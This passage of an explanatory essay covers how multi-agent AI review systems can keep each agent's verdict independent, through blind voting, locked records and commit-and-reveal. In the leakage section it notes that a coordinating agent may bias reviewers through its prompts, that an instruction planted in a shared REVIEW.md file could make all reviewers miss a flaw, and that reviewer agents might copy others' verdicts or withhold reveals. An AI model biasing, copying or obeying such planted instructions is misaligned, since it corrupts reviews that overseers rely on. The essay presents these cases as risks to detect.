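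People also struggled. On three of the tasks, the share who chose correctly rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the share rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

### Getting agents to share what only they know

The discussions failed mainly because agents left out the decisive facts. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, searched HiddenBench discussions between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents and found private facts stated in full in only 1.7% of cases. Their search would have missed paraphrases. Under the benchmark's instructions, agents must keep each message to one or two sentences, which probably makes omissions more common. Across three models, the final majority was right in 24% to 32% of discussions. The same models scored 34% to 37% when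 they saw only the question and the options.

Making disclosure compulsory almost solved the problem. On 18 tasks, Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent post all its information in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking agents to share all their information was less effective, and GPT-4.1 reached only 46.7% on the three tasks where this was tested.

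A lighter procedure also worked well. For two rounds, each agent named one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading answer might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. Three models scored 73% to 80% on the same 18 tasks, although nobody had told them that the facts were divided.

Results with looser instructions depend on the model. When Imel and colleagues asked agents to state their observations before recommending anything, the share of correct decisions based on the discussion rose from 31% to 56% for Llama 3.1 8B but did not reliably rise for Qwen2.5 7B. Longer discussions were not a substitute either, as GPT-4.1 did worse after 20 rounds than after 15.

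Babu and colleagues used a controller to steer the discussion. After each message, it checked how uncertain the agents were, how much they disagreed and whether the message added anything new. It then prompted an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact. A controller with simple fixed rules raised average accuracy to 83%. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the action that calls on agents who have said little.

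The steering takes a lot of computation, because the system may try every possible next step before choosing one. The comparison may also be inexact. The steered scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that they come from 45 of the 65 tasks, while the scores for ordinary discussion cover all 65.

After agents have shared their evidence, the way a system presents it can reintroduce the majority's influence. Imel and colleagues gave a model notes that named the agents who had stated each fact. The model gave extra weight to facts with several names, although they had several names only because the experimenters had given those facts to every agent. In tasks where the shared facts were misleading, removing the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 97.2%.

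Favouring facts that only one agent knows is not a safe alternative. Notes that gave priority to the rarest facts led to the right decision 90% to 97% of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but only 18% to 40% of the time when the useful facts were shared and the misleading ones private. Removing the labels also lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 11 points in the second case. The number of agents that mention a fact is informative only if they found it separately.

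## Building the protections into working systems

Whether agents reach a finding independently depends on the software that starts them and passes text between them. The makers of several current systems describe theirs in enough detail to show which protections it includes.

### What current systems keep apart

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans an investigation, starts three to five subagents at once, each searching in its own context, and merges their findings. If a user asks for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the lead agent divides the work among the subagents. When an early version gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, two subagents researched the same supply chains. Anthropic treated this overlap as a fault, which makes sense for research, but checking a result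 requires a second agent to do the same work.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lets developers define their own subagents, such as a code reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has read. Claude Code also offers agent teams. Anthropic recommends them for reviews where members look into different aspects of a problem and then challenge one another's findings.

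Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents read a proposed change on GitHub in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step removes false alarms by checking the findings against how the code behaves. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a related service that independently reproduces every finding before reporting it.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built LLM Council as a weekend project in late 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* quotes his description, in which several models answer a question, then review and rank one another's answers, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response. VentureBeat adds that the models rank the answers without seeing who wrote them. Like the Delphi method, the design collects answers privately and removes the names before anyone reads the answers. However, the chair writes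 its own synthesis instead of using a count. In the default setup the chair is a Gemini model, and so is one of the four members whose answers it reads.

| System | Separate contexts | Blind commitment | Early aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Yes, while subagents search | No, subagents answer different questions | No, the lead merges the findings |
| Claude Code subagents | Usually | Only if the developer adds it | Only if the developer adds it |
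| Agent teams | Only until members share findings | Not required | Not required |
| Code Review | Agents search in parallel | No, agents look for different problems | No, the system merges the findings |
| LLM Council | Yes, for the first answers | Yes, for the first answers | Partly, it keeps the answers but a chair combines them |

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of code changes at the company now receive substantive review comments, up from 16% before the service, and that engineers mark less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but they don't show how many flaws every agent missed, or whether the service works better than one in which the same agents read each other's work.

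Anthropic's multi-agent research system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test. But Anthropic estimates that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents use about 4 times as many. On a separate browsing benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens.

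The evidence on LLM Council is one user's impression. When Karpathy used it to discuss book chapters, the models consistently ranked GPT-5.1's answers highest, but he found them too wordy and preferred Gemini's. Models can evidently share a preference that their user doesn't, even when they judge anonymous answers.

### Dividing a task without checking the parts

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, keeping tools and prompts the same and matching computing budgets. The benchmarks included financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering.

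In the structure called independent, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs end to end, without comparing them or taking a vote. In the decentralised structure, agents debate. In the centralised structure, a coordinating agent assigns the work and checks the results. The hybrid structure is centralised but also lets agents message each other directly.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
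|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the records of the agents' steps, how much extra work the unchecked agents' coordination failures caused, not how often those agents failed. They failed only 1.18 times as often as one agent, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the average completion rates. Kim and colleagues' own estimate of this ratio is about 1.1 to 1.3.

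Error amplification also did not significantly predict success by itself once they controlled for other features of each structure. But they used a single amplification value for each structure across all six benchmarks, so their analysis could hardly have isolated the effect of amplification.

A coordinator reduced some kinds of error. Agents lost track of information they had already established at a rate of 8.3% with a coordinator and 24.1% when working independently. For logical contradictions, the rates were 9.1% and 16.8%. But whether a group with a coordinator did better than a single agent depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can study filings and news separately, agents with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent, and independent agents scored 57% higher. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, agents with a coordinator scored 50%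 lower than a single agent, and independent agents scored 70% lower.

The independent structure had no vote, so these results are not evidence against blind voting. Dividing a task among agents can add opportunities for error, while a majority vote on one question can correct individual errors. Suppose five agents are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. If each writes a different part of a report, all five parts are right only 59% of the time. If they all answer the same yes-or-no question instead, their majority is right 99% of the time. An error in one part of the report also causes no disagreement, because no other agent worked on that part.

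Correlated failures make the whole report more reliable but the majority vote less so. If all five agents always failed together, both would be right 90% of the time, which is higher for the report and lower for the vote than if they failed independently.

Anthropic's Code Review partly divides work this way. Verification can remove false alarms, but if only one agent looks for the kind of mistake in the Wasmtime change and misses it, there is no finding to verify. To protect against missed flaws, at least two agents need to look for the same kind of problem.

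### A protected procedure

A developer can combine the three protections in one procedure. The experiments described so far support individual steps, but none tested the whole sequence.

1. Write a neutral brief. It states the question, the possible answers and what counts as evidence, but not which answer anyone expects.
2. Start each agent in a new context that contains only the brief and the material to judge. Use different models if they are about equally accurate.
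3. Have each agent investigate alone, then submit a verdict, its reasons, the evidence it relied on and its confidence. Allow it to abstain.
4. Lock the record. An ordinary program saves each submission where no agent can read or change it.
5. Count the verdicts when all of them have arrived or the deadline has passed.
6. Hold a discussion only if it can add evidence, for example because the agents opened different files or because someone can run a test. Share the evidence first and keep the count sealed until everyone has read it.
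7. Ask for a second verdict in the same form, and save it beside the first.
8. Apply a rule, fixed before step 1, for which verdict decides.

The POIROT experiments support step 3. The tests of fresh sessions did not show that a new context reliably improves a single review, so using one in step 2 is a precaution.

Fadel and colleagues used a record like the one in step 4. In every round, each agent declared a position and a confidence level, which the system logged but never showed to any agent. The other agents saw only its written reasoning. Their opinions still converged, so a locked record preserves the first verdicts but doesn't keep later ones independent.

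The rule in step 8 prevents whoever runs the system from looking at both counts and choosing the more convenient one. The rule might be to use the second count only if the discussion produced evidence that someone outside the group can check.

### Five agents, split three to two

Suppose five agents review the Wasmtime change (all numbers in this example are invented). Under the project's rule, a change needs at least four "safe" verdicts, and the second count replaces the first only if the discussion produced a test that anyone can rerun.

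| Agent | What it read at first | First verdict and confidence | Second verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Changed lines | Safe, 70% | Flawed, 95% |
| B | Changed lines | Safe, 65% | Flawed, 90% |
| C | Changed lines and existing tests | Safe, 80% | Safe, 60% |
| D | Changed lines and calling code | Flawed, 90% | Flawed, 97% |
| E | Changed lines | Flawed, 60% | Flawed, 95% |

The first count is three to two for "safe". The confidence figures make the result look even closer. Converted to probabilities of a flaw, they are 30%, 35%, 20%, 90% and 60%, which average 47%.

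According to the record, only D opened the calling code, so a discussion can give the other agents new evidence. The system sends everyone that code and D's note about the two numberings, but not the count or D's name. E proposes a test that creates a module with one imported table and one of its own, then calls the function. A program runs the test, and the function fills the wrong table.

The second count is four to one for "flawed". The project goes by this count because anyone can rerun the test, so it rejects the change. C still objects that real programs rarely import tables, and the maintainer can read that objection in the record.

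Suppose that D had not opened the calling code and had voted "flawed" on a vague suspicion. The discussion might have produced only arguments that the changed lines look harmless, and all five agents might then have voted "safe". Under the rule, the first count would still decide, and because it had only three "safe" verdicts, the change would go to a person for review instead of passing unanimously.

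### How verdicts leak between agents

The main agent that coordinates the reviewers can reveal its opinion in the prompts it sends them. According to Anthropic, the prompt is the only content that passes from the main agent to a fresh subagent. In Claude Code the main agent writes this prompt, even if the user asks for a subagent by name. If the main agent has already decided that a change is routine, it may tell all five reviewers to "confirm that this tidying is safe". To detect this, the developer can save every prompt and compare it with the approved brief. The approved brief may also be leading. To check, the developer can ask people who have seen only the briefs to guess which answer the writer expected. If they guess correctly more often than chance over many briefs, the briefs are leading.

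Shared files can also make agents' judgements less independent. Most Claude Code subagents load the project's general instruction files, and Code Review inserts the contents of REVIEW.md into every agent's instructions with the highest priority. If that file included an instruction to ignore code that fills tables, every agent would probably miss the Wasmtime flaw. Subagents also usually receive a list of recent commits, so a commit message such as "reviewed, no problems" could reach all of them. A log of everything each agent loads or opens will show most of these leaks. The developer can also plant a harmless, distinctive phrase in one agent's notes and search the other agents' contexts for it.

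When Claude Code runs subagents in sequence, each reports to the main agent, which passes on what it considers relevant to the next. This might include an earlier verdict, such as "two reviewers found nothing". Timestamps provide a simple check, because a prompt completed before the first verdict arrived can't contain any verdicts. But an agent can also receive text after its prompt, so the developer should remove the tool that lets subagents message one another.

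A resumed subagent keeps everything from its earlier work, and a fork inherits the main agent's whole conversation. By default, Claude Code lets the main agent start forks on its own, so a developer who wants separate reviewers needs to turn that setting off and start new subagents instead of resuming old ones.

Retries can create agreement by chance. Suppose five agents each answer "safe" or "flawed" independently and with equal probability. On average, one vote in 16 will be unanimous, so a system that repeats the vote until all five agree will need an average of 16 attempts. The maintainer then sees five matching verdicts on a question that the agents could not answer. The system should fix the number of attempts in advance, allow a retry only when an answer is missing or unreadable, and log every attempt. If the log contains more readable verdicts than agents for one round, someone has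 rerun the vote.

### Committing when nobody trusts the collector

The locked record works if everyone trusts the program that keeps it. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems where one organisation controls all the agents from systems where different parties run them, possibly with conflicting aims. If one organisation runs all five reviewers, it can withhold each verdict from the other agents until all five have been submitted.

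If different companies supply the reviewers and earn a fee for each correct verdict, a company could save money by waiting and copying the others' verdicts. Companies might also suspect that whoever collects the verdicts is passing them to a competitor. Commit-and-reveal solves both problems without a trusted collector.

It uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short code. Anyone can calculate the code from the text, but nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. Each reviewer chooses a long random number, called a salt, and publishes

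commitment = hash(question, reviewer's name, verdict, reasons, salt)

Once every reviewer has published a commitment or the deadline has passed, they all reveal their verdicts, reasons and salts. Anyone can then recalculate the codes. If a reviewer has changed its verdict, the recalculated code will not match its commitment.

The salt keeps the verdict secret until then. If the hash covered only the question, the name and one of two verdicts, a competitor could calculate both possible codes and see which one matched. Including the reviewer's name stops a lazy reviewer from publishing a copy of someone else's commitment, waiting for that reviewer to reveal its verdict and salt, and then submitting the same ones.

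The procedure still needs a rule for reviewers that refuse to reveal. The last reviewer to reveal can see all the other verdicts and may stay silent if its own looks wrong. The organisers could count silence as a wrong answer or make the reviewer forfeit a deposit. Commit-and-reveal also can't stop reviewers from sharing answers privately before they commit.

### Calls and delay

With five agents, the procedures differ in how many responses they need and how many times the system has to wait. A response here means everything an agent contributes in one round, which may involve opening many files.

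| Procedure | Responses | Rounds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 1 |
| Blind verdicts and a count | 5 | 1 |
| Verdicts given in turn | 5 | 5 |
| Protected procedure with a discussion | 10 | 2 |
| LLM Council with five members and a chair | 11 | 3 |
| Debate with two revisions | 15 | 3 |

Blind verdicts are the fastest way to get five answers, because no agent has to wait for another. If 40% of questions lead to a discussion, the protected procedure needs an average of seven responses per question. Running a test takes extra time, and each round lasts as long as its slowest agent. Commit-and-reveal adds no model responses, but every party has to be available twice, to commit and then to reveal.

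At published prices, Anthropic's Code Review costs $15 to $25 per change on average and takes about 20 minutes. Ultrareview typically costs $5 to $25 and takes 5 to 10 minutes. These prices cover whole systems, so they don't show how much keeping the agents' contexts separate adds to the cost.

One clear drawback of separation is that a fresh agent has to read the relevant files itself, whereas a fork can reuse text that the system has already processed. Anthropic notes that a fork is therefore cheaper than a fresh subagent when both need the same background. But the fork saves money by reusing the earlier conversation, which a reviewer should not see if it has to judge the change independently.
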